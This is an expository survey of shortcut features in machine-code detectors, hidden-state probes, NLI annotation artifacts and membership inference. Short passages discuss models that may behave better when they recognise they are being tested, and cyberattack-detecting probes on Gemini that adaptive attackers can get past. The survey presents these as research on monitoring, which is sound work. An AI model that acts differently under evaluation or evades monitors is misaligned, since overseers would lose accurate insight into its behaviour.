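A detector of machine-written code must decide whether a person or a language model wrote a program. Universities want such detectors for programming assignments, and employers want them for hiring tests. Unlike finding vulnerabilities or clones, this task cannot be solved from what a program does, because a person and a model can write exactly the same program. A detector has to rely on habits, such as how the author comments, names things and indents, so length and layout can be fair evidence. But habits differ between programming languages, between contest solutions and company code, and between language models, so a clue that works on one collection may fail on another.

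### SemEval-2026 Task 13

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. Task 13 of the 2026 edition had three parts. Subtask A was to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a program. Subtask B was to identify which of ten families of language model wrote it, if any. Subtask C was to sort programs into four categories: human, machine, a mixture of the two, and machine code designed to pass as human.

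The training set for Subtask A contains 500,000 programs, 47.7% of them written by humans, and the validation set contains another 100,000. All are solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, C++ or Java, and 91.5% of the training programs are in Python. The hidden test set adds five languages (Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript) as well as research and production code. In its call for participation, SemEval gives the example of a system trained on competitive programming that must recognise machine-written code on GitHub.

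The organisers also released 1,000 labelled test examples, of which 77.7% are human-written, according to *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains* (Khamitov, 2026). The class balance therefore changes as well as the languages. The official measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine code. On the released sample, a program that always answers "human" would score 0.44, and one that flips a coin would score about 0.46.

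### A length clue that changes direction

Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, give the mean length of the training programs in characters:

| | Human | Machine | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 442 | 1,027 | 91.5% |
| C++ | 1,943 | 1,254 | 4.7% |
| Java | 2,716 | 1,409 | 3.9% |

Machine-written code is on average more than twice as long as human code in Python, but shorter in C++ and Java. Suppose a detector learns from the Python programs to label everything above 735 characters, the midpoint between the two means, as machine-written. The average human program in C++ or Java is far longer than that, so the detector mislabels it. It labels the average machine program correctly, but only because it flags almost any program of ordinary length in those languages. Raising the cutoff to 1,600 characters makes the detector wrong about all four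 C++ and Java averages, because the human averages are above the cutoff and the machine averages are below it. To separate them by length, it would have to label the shorter programs as machine-written instead.

A random split would hardly reveal the problem, because C++ and Java together make up less than 9% of the data. Across the whole training set, machine-written programs average 1,053 characters and human-written ones 600, so the rule that longer programs are machine-written looks sound.

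A few huge files may account for part of the reversal in mean length, since the median human program has only 319 characters and the longest has 475,000. Medians for each language would show whether they do. Many contest programmers also paste a long template of helper code into every C++ or Java solution, which could make the human code longer but has little to do with how people write code elsewhere.

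The trained networks have many clues besides length. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained UniXcoder on Subtask A and then repeated the experiment with every program cut to 64 tokens. This hides most differences in length, but macro-F1 on the validation set fell only from 0.993 to 0.946.

### Whitespace and other hand-made features

Layout is one of those clues. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (Nirob, Ehsan et al., 2026) compares two detectors on 600,000 programs, mostly in Python. One is a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that uses hand-crafted features such as line lengths, naming habits and the number of loops. The other applies logistic regression to CodeBERT's embeddings.

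| | F1 | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 0.971 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| CodeBERT embeddings | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.994 |

The features that contributed most to the forest were the average number of leading spaces per line, the average number of leading tabs, and the share of blank lines, followed by the estimated depth of the syntax tree. A detector can therefore perform as well as one that uses CodeBERT's embeddings while relying heavily on indentation.

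These are legitimate habits to look for, but they may not transfer to other code. Go's standard formatter indents with tabs, so a detector that had learned to associate tabs with human authors would tend to classify all formatted Go code as human-written. Many companies also run a formatter on everything their programmers write, which removes most personal habits of layout.

Nirob and colleagues suggest that embeddings are more robust to distribution shift, but their experiment does not show this. Both detectors had the same F1 on the test set as on the validation set. The 500,000 training and 100,000 test programs also match the sizes of SemEval's training and validation sets, so the test programs probably came from the same source as the training programs, and the scores probably measure detection only on code similar to the training data.

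### Scores on new languages and sources

The SemEval entries tested detectors under unfamiliar conditions. The table gives the macro-F1 scores that Khamitov and Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, obtained on a labelled sample of 1,000 test programs.

| | Tested by | Validation | Test sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made statistics | Khamitov | 0.967 | 0.324 |
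| TF-IDF | Khamitov | 0.970 | 0.300 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | Khamitov | 0.988 | 0.403 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | Khamitov | 0.988 | 0.243 |
| GraphCodeBERT embeddings | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.982 | 0.251 |
| CodeT5+ embeddings | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.975 | 0.494 |

All six detectors were nearly perfect on the validation set, but five of them then scored below 0.44, the score of a program that labels everything "human". The simple detectors' scores fell about as much as those of the neural networks. Features that people can understand evidently do not prevent this drop if they are tied to Python contest solutions. ModernBERT, a general-purpose language model that accepts much longer inputs than CodeBERT, did worst, so Khamitov concludes that cutting off long programs was not the only cause of the drop.

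Yotkova and colleagues did much better with two features: the comment ratio, which is the share of lines that are comments, and the verb-comment ratio, which is the share of words in the comments that are verbs. A ten-line function whose only comment is "Compute the sum and return it" has a comment ratio of 0.1 and a verb-comment ratio of 2/6, or 0.33. A decision tree that makes at most two checks on these ratios scored 0.656 on the official test.

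They then added fixed rules for classifying a program as machine-written, which raised the score to 0.674. One rule applies when more than 30% of a program's lines look like ordinary prose, and another when a line contains only the name of a programming language, such as "python". Chatbots put this label at the top of a block of code, and people sometimes copy it along with the code. The label is real evidence that a machine wrote the code, but a careful dataset builder or a cheating student would delete it.

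When Yotkova and colleagues gave logistic regression the two ratios and a measure of syntax errors near the end of the program, macro-F1 was 0.648 on the validation set and 0.639 on the test set. The fall is small partly because the validation score was already low, since the detector did not use most of the clues that make contest solutions in Python easy to classify.

Comments also gave Khamitov the best results. A classifier given only the comments, converted to numbers by a general language model, scored 0.671 on the released sample and 0.638 on the official test. Explanatory comments are probably similar across programming languages because they are written in English. Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), in *WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, likewise found that comments help identify which model family wrote a program. Comments are still a stylistic feature, though. Chauhan and Nur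 show a heavily commented GPT-4 function that their detector classified as human-written, apparently because it resembled a tutorial.

Fine-tuned networks can do better than the two comment ratios if their training prepares them for new languages. These are some of the scores on the official test:

| | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Ispas and Nisioi | 0.737 |
| Two comment ratios and fixed rules | 0.674 |
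| Comments only, Khamitov | 0.638 |
| CodeBERT, organisers' baseline | 0.305 |
| TF-IDF, Ispas and Nisioi | 0.266 |

Ispas and Nisioi came sixth of 81 teams with the same network as the organisers' baseline. They trained it on two languages at a time and used the third to choose the threshold for flagging a program as machine-written, with equal numbers of human and machine programs from each language. They also hid some comments, numbers and text strings during training, and split long programs into 900-character pieces. They did not test these steps separately, so it is unclear which ones helped. On a labelled part of the test data, the network misclassified 14% of C++ and Java programs, 19% of C programs and 20% of JavaScript programs.

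Creo, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *COODetect at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, addressed differences between languages by rescaling each program's scores relative to other programs in the same language. This is sensible for a clue such as length. It can correct for Java programs being longer in general, but not for a clue whose meaning is reversed in Java. Their system reached 0.602.

Chauhan and Nur report a higher figure than any of these, 0.845 for UniXcoder, but it is hard to interpret. Their per-class results imply that about half of the test programs were machine-written, compared with 22% of the released sample, and that accuracy was about 0.85 instead of the 0.892 they report.

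Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the task's organisers, built a broader benchmark called *AICD Bench*. They conclude that detectors are still far from usable in practice, particularly under distribution shift.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

Some of the low scores come from a badly placed threshold. In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general-purpose language model with 27 billion parameters. It scored 0.480 on the official test at the usual threshold, which flags a program when the model's probability for "machine" exceeds 0.5. With no further training, it scored 0.698 and came tenth when they flagged only programs with a probability of 1.0. In *Bitzkrieg at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, D., S and colleagues (2026) raised the score of a pair of CodeBERT models from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating their outputs, also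 without more training.

These detectors still ranked machine programs above human ones to some extent, but they gave high scores to far too many human programs. Test programs average 1,421 characters, compared with 837 in training, so a detector that scores longer programs as more likely to be machine-written would make this mistake. Comparing human and machine programs of similar length within each language would show how much length contributes.

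A corrected threshold may not transfer either. Khamitov raised a syntax-tree detector's score from 0.314 to 0.549 by choosing the threshold that worked best on the released sample, but the tuned detector scored only 0.467 on the official test. Finding a good threshold also requires labelled examples from the new source, which a university checking assignments may not have.

Moving the threshold cannot help a detector whose scores carry no information about authorship. G, M and colleagues (2026) report in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* that CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.994 to 0.353, with a recall of 87.9% and a precision of 22.1%. If the share of machine code was the same as in the released sample, CodeBERT flagged 88% of machine programs and 89% of human ones, so a flag at that threshold does not indicate who wrote the program.

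### Class collapse

A detector that gives nearly every input the same label has undergone class collapse. Accuracy can hide this completely, as it does in Subtask B, where human programs make up 88.4% of the training data and ten families of language model make up the rest. Chauhan and Nur fine-tuned CodeBERT on these data and got 88.4% accuracy, but a macro-F1 of only 0.086.

A program that always answers "human" has an F1 of 0.94 for human code and zero for each of the ten families, so its macro-F1 is 0.94/11, or 0.085. Chauhan and Nur give 0.091 for this baseline and conclude that their network did worse, but the network and the baseline are practically equal. They then retrained the network with a heavier penalty for mistakes on rare families. Macro-F1 on the validation set rose to 0.345 while accuracy fell to 78.7%, so selecting by accuracy would favor the original network, which had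 learned almost nothing.

Equal class sizes make collapse easier to notice, because accuracy falls to 50%, but that figure alone looks the same as random guessing. The F1 for a single class is no safer, since it depends on which class counts as positive:

| Answer given to every program | Accuracy | F1, human positive | F1, machine positive | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Machine" | 50% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
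| "Human" | 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested detectors on 18 programming problems in C++, Java and Python. Each problem had one human solution and one from each of seven code generators, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and StarCoder. Human code was the positive class. Two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPTSniffer, had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.00 for every generator, so they called everything machine-written. GPT-3.5, which was given each program and asked about its author, had an accuracy of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67 for five of the seven generators, the same scores it would get by calling everything human.

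Djire argues that detectors have a "half-life" and become obsolete as code generators change. This is plausible, but the collapse of the two detectors is poor evidence for it. They recognised all the machine-written programs and failed on the human-written ones, which were the same 18 programs in every comparison. A new generator cannot change how a detector scores code that people wrote. The seven generators also all come from a dataset published in 2024, so the study does not track detectors over time. A direct test would run one detector on solutions to the same problems by successive versions of a model, and measure whether it detects fewer of the later versions' solutions.

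The results for Claude Sonnet 5 are better evidence that detection depends on the generator. When the prompt told it to examine comments, names and libraries first, its accuracy was 0.94 at telling human programs from ChatGPT's and 0.49 at telling them from those of CodeWhisperer, Amazon's coding assistant. These accuracies and the corresponding F1 scores imply that it caught about 94% of ChatGPT's programs and 7% of CodeWhisperer's, while recognising roughly nine in ten human programs in both cases.

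GPT-5-mini did best, with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.96 when it only had to name the author. Asking it to consider style and purpose first lowered its F1 to between 0.25 and 0.40. However, some of these figures are impossible for 18 human-written and 18 machine-written programs. For example, an accuracy of 0.83 cannot occur with an F1 of 0.40, so the calculation may have left out some of the model's answers.

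Each comparison uses 36 programs, so one program changes the accuracy by almost three percentage points, and an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points. Most of the differences between generators are therefore too small to interpret. The collapse is clearer, because a detector that wrongly flags all 18 human programs would probably flag at least 85% of similar human programs. But those 18 programs are short solutions to programming exercises, so they are weak evidence of how often the detector would wrongly flag larger programs.

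## Prompt length and format in probes of a model's hidden states

Most of the classifiers described so far take a text, or features computed from it, as input. A probe, like those that ranked vulnerable and fixed functions, instead takes a language model's activations, or hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model has, and some companies use them to monitor models. Probes can also rely on surface features, because activations reflect the length and format of a text as well as its content. According to *How Much is Left?* (2026), a probe can even predict from a model's activations how much text the model has yet to write.

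### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, record the list *h* at a chosen layer and token, and fit one weight per number, usually by logistic regression:

P(label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

The model stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new examples, it is reasonable to infer that the model has already computed something relevant, because a weighted sum is too simple to work out the answer by itself. Researchers often conclude from this that the model "knows" the property, but the relevant information could be as trivial as the length of the prompt.

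Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether activations predict that a model will solve a programming problem before it has written any code. The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which solved 178 of 444 contest problems at its first attempt. Di Cicco recorded 2,560 activations at the last token of each prompt, and did the following for 50 random splits of the problems:

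1. Rescale each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Combine correlated activations into a smaller set of numbers that keeps 95% of the variation.
3. Fit a logistic regression on 80% of the problems, using only these to choose the layer, and test it on the rest.

The probe's average AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so some of the probe's success could have come from length.

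### Removing length from the activations

Residualisation fits a straight line that predicts each activation from a nuisance variable, here prompt length, then subtracts the prediction. The table shows this for one activation and four invented prompts, using the line 0.5 + 0.01 × length.

| Length | Code passes | Activation | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
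| 200 | yes | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 300 | no | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 400 | yes | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The residuals have no linear relationship with length, but they are still positive for prompts whose code passes and negative for the others. If the activation only measured length, the residuals would all be zero.

Di Cicco residualised all 2,560 activations and retrained the probe. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842, so it kept about 90% of its lead over chance. The published margins of about ±0.01 reflect only the differences between random splits of the same 444 problems. For a new set of problems, the margin would be about ±0.035, which is still far too small to explain the gap between the probe and prompt length.

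Residualisation can leave nonlinear traces of length behind. Suppose another activation is 1 for the 400-token prompt and 0 for the other three. It depends only on length, but its residuals are 0.2, −0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, so each length still has a different value. This probably matters little in Di Cicco's data. A random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network, each given only the prompt length, did no better than 0.657, so even a probe that recovered the exact length would gain little from it. Comparing only prompts of similar length, as in the length-matched evaluation on PrimeVul, would avoid the assumption of a straight line.

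The procedure can also remove real signal. If harder problems have longer prompts, an activation that represents difficulty will correlate with length, and residualisation will remove the part they share. Some or all of the 0.039 drop may therefore come from losing legitimate information about difficulty, so it does not measure how much the probe relied on length as a shortcut.

Prompts have surface features besides length. Di Cicco did not test a bag-of-words classifier, which could pick up terms typical of hard problems.

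### Predicting the problem or the program

A probe that reads only the prompt can't contain information about mistakes that the model has not made yet. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, show how much this matters. They had two models write ten programs for each problem, ran the programs to see which passed, and trained probes on activations from different moments. They then calculated AUROC over all programs and over pairs of programs for the same problem. These are the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B:

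| Where the probe reads | All programs | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| When the model judges the finished code | 0.886 | 0.553 |

The probe at the end of the prompt scores close to chance in the last column, as expected, because all ten programs share one prompt. But overall it scores as well as the probes that read the code. A probe can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.89 without any information about the particular program.

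Di Cicco's probe reads activations at the same position, so it probably predicts which problems the model tends to solve. That helps in deciding which programs to test most carefully, but not in choosing the best of several programs for one problem. Campos and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of AUROC.

By contrast, a probe at the end of the code from their other model, gpt-oss-20b, reached 0.781 on programs for the same problem, so that model's activations do contain information about individual programs. But the score fell to 0.623 when the programming language changed between training and testing.

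### When the source and the label coincide

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems, 250 from each of three benchmarks. Each benchmark represented one type of reasoning: deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalising from examples) or abductive (finding the best explanation). A linear probe identified the type with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used residualisation to remove everything that the source benchmark, the number of answer options and response length predicted linearly. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

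That conclusion is too strong, because the procedure would have given nearly the same result whatever the probe had detected, even a perfect internal representation of reasoning type. Every deductive problem came from one benchmark, every inductive one from another and every abductive one from the third, so removing the source also removed the label. When the nuisance variable is the source, the prediction for each activation is essentially its average over that source, and subtracting it gives all three sources the same average. Suppose an activation is 5 and 7 for two deductive problems and 1 and 3 for two inductive ones. After subtracting the averages of 6 and 2, the values are −1 and 1 for both types, and a linear probe can't tell them apart.

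Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. They leave it to later work to try a milder test that removes only the number of options and the response length. They do show that the 100% score is not evidence of separate types of reasoning, since a probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%.

One of their supporting figures, 33.3% accuracy from the number of options alone, also looks wrong. The abductive problems have two options and all the others have four, so labeling the two-option problems abductive and the rest deductive would get 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7%.

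In *Confound-leakage* (2023), Hamdan, Love and colleagues had already studied the extreme case in which the nuisance variable is the label itself. On ten standard datasets, removing it from the features made logistic regression worse, as expected, but made nonlinear classifiers better on most of the datasets. In an example with bank customers, a small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It reached 0.99 even when the researchers first shuffled the features at random, which destroys the features' information about the label.

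Subtracting each class's average from a feature can reveal the label. If a feature takes only whole numbers and averages 2.1 in one class and 2.2 in the other, a value of 2 becomes −0.1 in the first class and −0.2 in the second. A decision tree can then tell the classes apart by the decimals. Linear probes are much less vulnerable to this, but researchers who residualise activations for a nonlinear probe should repeat the test with shuffled activations.

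### Changing the format of the prompts

Researchers can break the link between format and label by writing new prompts. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to show whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. Such probes matter for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave better during them. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose.

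Devbunova first matched the two groups by length, then had another language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark-style questions, for example with four answer options. A probe trained in the usual way on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational prompts from a dialogue benchmark. Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe seems to have detected the template rather than the style of language.

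Devbunova's new probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the dialogue prompts. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the underlying concept, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark and the rewriting model's style. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, which suggests that it had not learned a general concept of a test.

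### Steering as a check

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. Steering is a way to test this. While the model generates text, researchers add a multiple of some direction *v* to its activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The direction can be the probe's weights or the difference between the average activations of two classes. If moving the hidden states along this direction changes the output as predicted, and changes it more than random directions of the same size do, the model probably uses that direction. The random directions are needed for comparison because any large enough change to the hidden states alters the output.

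In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes predicted a model's final answer before the model wrote out its reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction changed the answer more effectively than steering in an orthogonal direction in every case, although orthogonal steering also had a considerable effect.

Sahoo and colleagues found no clear difference between steering a model from one reasoning type towards another and steering it in random directions. They tested at most 15 problems that the model had got wrong. It solved 40.0% of them when steered towards the other reasoning type, and an average of 31.7% across 20 random directions. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (*p* = 0.286). With 15 problems, the difference is little more than one problem, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

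Even a clear failure to steer does not mean that a probe relies on a spurious feature, because a probe can accurately detect a property without finding a direction that controls it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model to combine six numbers to reach a target in an arithmetic puzzle. Towards the end of the model's written solution, probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, but steering along the directions they tried did not consistently improve its answers.

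A probe can also fail on directions that control the model's output. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, Campos and colleagues found six directions that together controlled the model's verdict on whether a program was correct. Copying the values along these directions from one input to another produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But when the programming language changed, a probe on the same directions predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58.

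### Locating a mistake by length

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared probes with a length rule on the harder task of finding the step where a long mathematical solution goes wrong. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To label the steps, they had the model continue each wrong solution several times from different points. The failing step is the first one after which at most 10% of continuations succeed, whether from there or from any later point tested.

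These steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through, which suggests a trivial baseline. For a solution with *L* steps, the length rule predicts step

*t* = round(*f* × (*L* − 1))

where *f* is a single number fitted on other solutions. If *f* is 0.75, the prediction for a 21-step solution is step 15. The table shows how often each method came within two steps of the failing one.

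| | Probe | Length rule | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
| 8B model | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The probes are small transformers, so they can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe. The probes in the two rows have different designs. For the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues trained the probe to identify the failing step, and its score does not differ significantly from the rule's. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe that estimates the chance of success after each step.

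The probes seem to have some information that the length rule lacks, even though the two methods tied on the 4B model. In each run, exactly one of the two methods found the failing step in 32% to 37% of solutions, which implies that at least one of them found it in roughly 63%. An average of five probes also beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training variants.

The experiment may also understate what activations contain. The labels are based on only a few continuations per point, so many are probably off by a few steps. A recording error also caused the activations to be taken up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the solutions, the activations meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step.

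Probes did somewhat better at predicting whether the final answer was right. Their AUROC was 0.81 for both models, against 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and the position of the answer. After the researchers removed the effects of length, difficulty and three other variables from the probe's scores, its AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. These lower figures can't be compared fairly with the text classifier's, because that classifier could still use such clues. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier as an extra feature raised its AUROC by about 0.04, which is a better measure of what the activations add.

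Whether a probe looks useful can depend on the baseline. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe beat a TF-IDF classifier by 0.11, but it beat a classifier fitted to the model's own uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper recommends the second comparison as the default because it shows whether reading the activations is worth the effort.

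### Probes as monitors

Probes are attractive as monitors because they read activations the model already computes, so they add very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts do poorly on long ones. One reason is that many probes average their scores over all tokens. If 20 harmful tokens score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt but 0.002 in a 10,000-token one, and no single threshold works well for both. They reduced this problem by using the highest scores instead of the average. They also passed uncertain cases to a language model. This combination missed fewer attacks than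 the language model alone and used the language model on less than 10% of prompts, but it did little against attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor.

A change of programming language also weakens probes. Campos and colleagues compared a probe for program correctness with a simpler signal, the probability that the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the program is correct:

| AUROC | Same language | New language |
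|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b, probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The probe's large lead shrank to 0.035 for one model and disappeared for the other. Probes that predict whether to trust the model's own verdict did even worse when they were trained on contest problems and tested on more practical tasks. Their scores fell from 0.699 and 0.829 to 0.48, slightly below chance. Campos and colleagues suggest using such signals to decide which programs need a more resource-intensive check, not to replace the check.

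Good average performance can also hide the failures that matter most in monitoring. The correctness probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on the 8B model gave well-calibrated probabilities overall. But among wrong solutions with a single failing step partway through, it rated 81% as more likely right than wrong. Devbunova similarly warns that a test-awareness probe that responds to a prompt's layout may lead developers to overestimate how well a model can recognise a test.

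## Classifiers that never see the evidence, in language inference and training-data detection

A probe has access to everything a model has computed, so researchers have to subtract surface features or rewrite them one at a time. A blunter method is to withhold the information that the task requires and check whether the classifier still scores well. Function-level vulnerability datasets omit the calling code as a side effect of their design, but researchers in two other fields have removed the evidence on purpose. In natural language inference, they use a partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only one of the two sentences it should compare. In training-data detection, they use a blind baseline, which predicts whether a model was trained on a text without querying the model.

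### Traces left by crowd workers

MNLI tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis sentence follows from a premise sentence (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Its predecessor, SNLI, has about 570,000 sentence pairs.

The makers of SNLI showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions included this example:

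| | |
|---|---|
| Premise | Two dogs are running through a field. |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for habits in the workers' writing. For entailment, the workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption did not mention. For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. Cats are common in the contradictions, probably because so many photographs show dogs. The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the example, which contains both "animals" and "outdoors".

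The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed.

Researchers call such traces annotation artifacts. Examples that contain them can still be labeled correctly, unlike the mislabeled examples in BigVul. For instance, "A man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man playing football, but it also contradicts nearly every other caption, so a classifier can guess the label without reading the caption.

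### Scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the best published results that Poliak and colleagues list for models given both sentences.

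| | Always the most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only | Best full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| MNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 83.2 |

On SNLI, the best full model beat always guessing the most common label by 55 percentage points, and a network trained without the premise beat it by 35.

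Poliak and colleagues tested the hypothesis-only network on ten datasets, and on six it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On one of the six it reached 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. That dataset asks about properties of the people and things in an event, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges are usually aware of what happens in their courts, so some of this success may come from world knowledge rather than an artifact. The four datasets where the network did not beat that baseline are also the smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too few examples to learn their artifacts.

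Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had classified correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. Three strong models that read both sentences scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the easy pairs but only 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard ones, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The scores on the hard pairs are also evidence that the models used the premise, because fastText gets every hard pair wrong by definition, and a model with only the same clues would do very badly on them. Some hard pairs are probably difficult for other reasons too.

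Deleting the easy pairs from a dataset can create new clues. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels.

### Language inference today

Language models have now largely saturated ordinary natural language inference. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) contrasts this with inference about mathematical texts, where the models it tested still had room to improve. It also agrees with an earlier finding that most remaining "errors" are on pairs that people disagree about too. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that systems should identify the ambiguities behind such disagreements instead of treating them as noise around one true label.

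The artifacts persist, and language models can make them worse when they replace crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and had each write about 134,000 hypotheses. BERT, trained on hypotheses alone, classified between 86% and 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. For contradictions, GPT-4 often wrote that somebody is swimming in a pool, and by the published counts "swimming" occurs in about a third of them. Checking labels one by one would not have revealed the problem, because Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI.

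*SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a hypothesis-only test as a routine check. On its normal set, two models with 27 billion parameters had an F1 of about 87% with the premise and 21% to 24% without it, which is below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. This is some evidence, but not strong evidence, that the hypotheses don't give away the labels. Answering "neutral" every time gives a macro-F1 of about 17% on three equal classes, so the models may have scored low because they answered "neutral" more often when the premise was missing. Unless they were trained on the hypotheses, as fastText was on SNLI, they also had no chance to learn the dataset's artifacts.

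### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. An author may want to know this about a book, and a researcher about the questions in a benchmark. Most methods, which the field calls attacks, start from the model's loss on the text:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(token *k* | earlier tokens)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The loss is 0.69 if every probability is 0.5, and 1.39 if every one is 0.25. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text is a member of the training set. But plain or commonplace text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it.

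To measure how well an attack works, researchers need texts known to be in the model's training data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). Ideally they would split a collection at random and train a model on one half, but training a large language model is extremely expensive, so many studies used dates to label texts instead. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages about events from after the start of 2023 as non-members. These labels are correct for most models trained between those dates.

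Dates also make the benchmark easy to solve without a model. If one snippet begins "The 2014 final took place in Lyon" and another begins "The 2023 final took place in Lyon", anyone who knows how the benchmark was built can tell that the 2014 snippet is the member.

### Blind baselines

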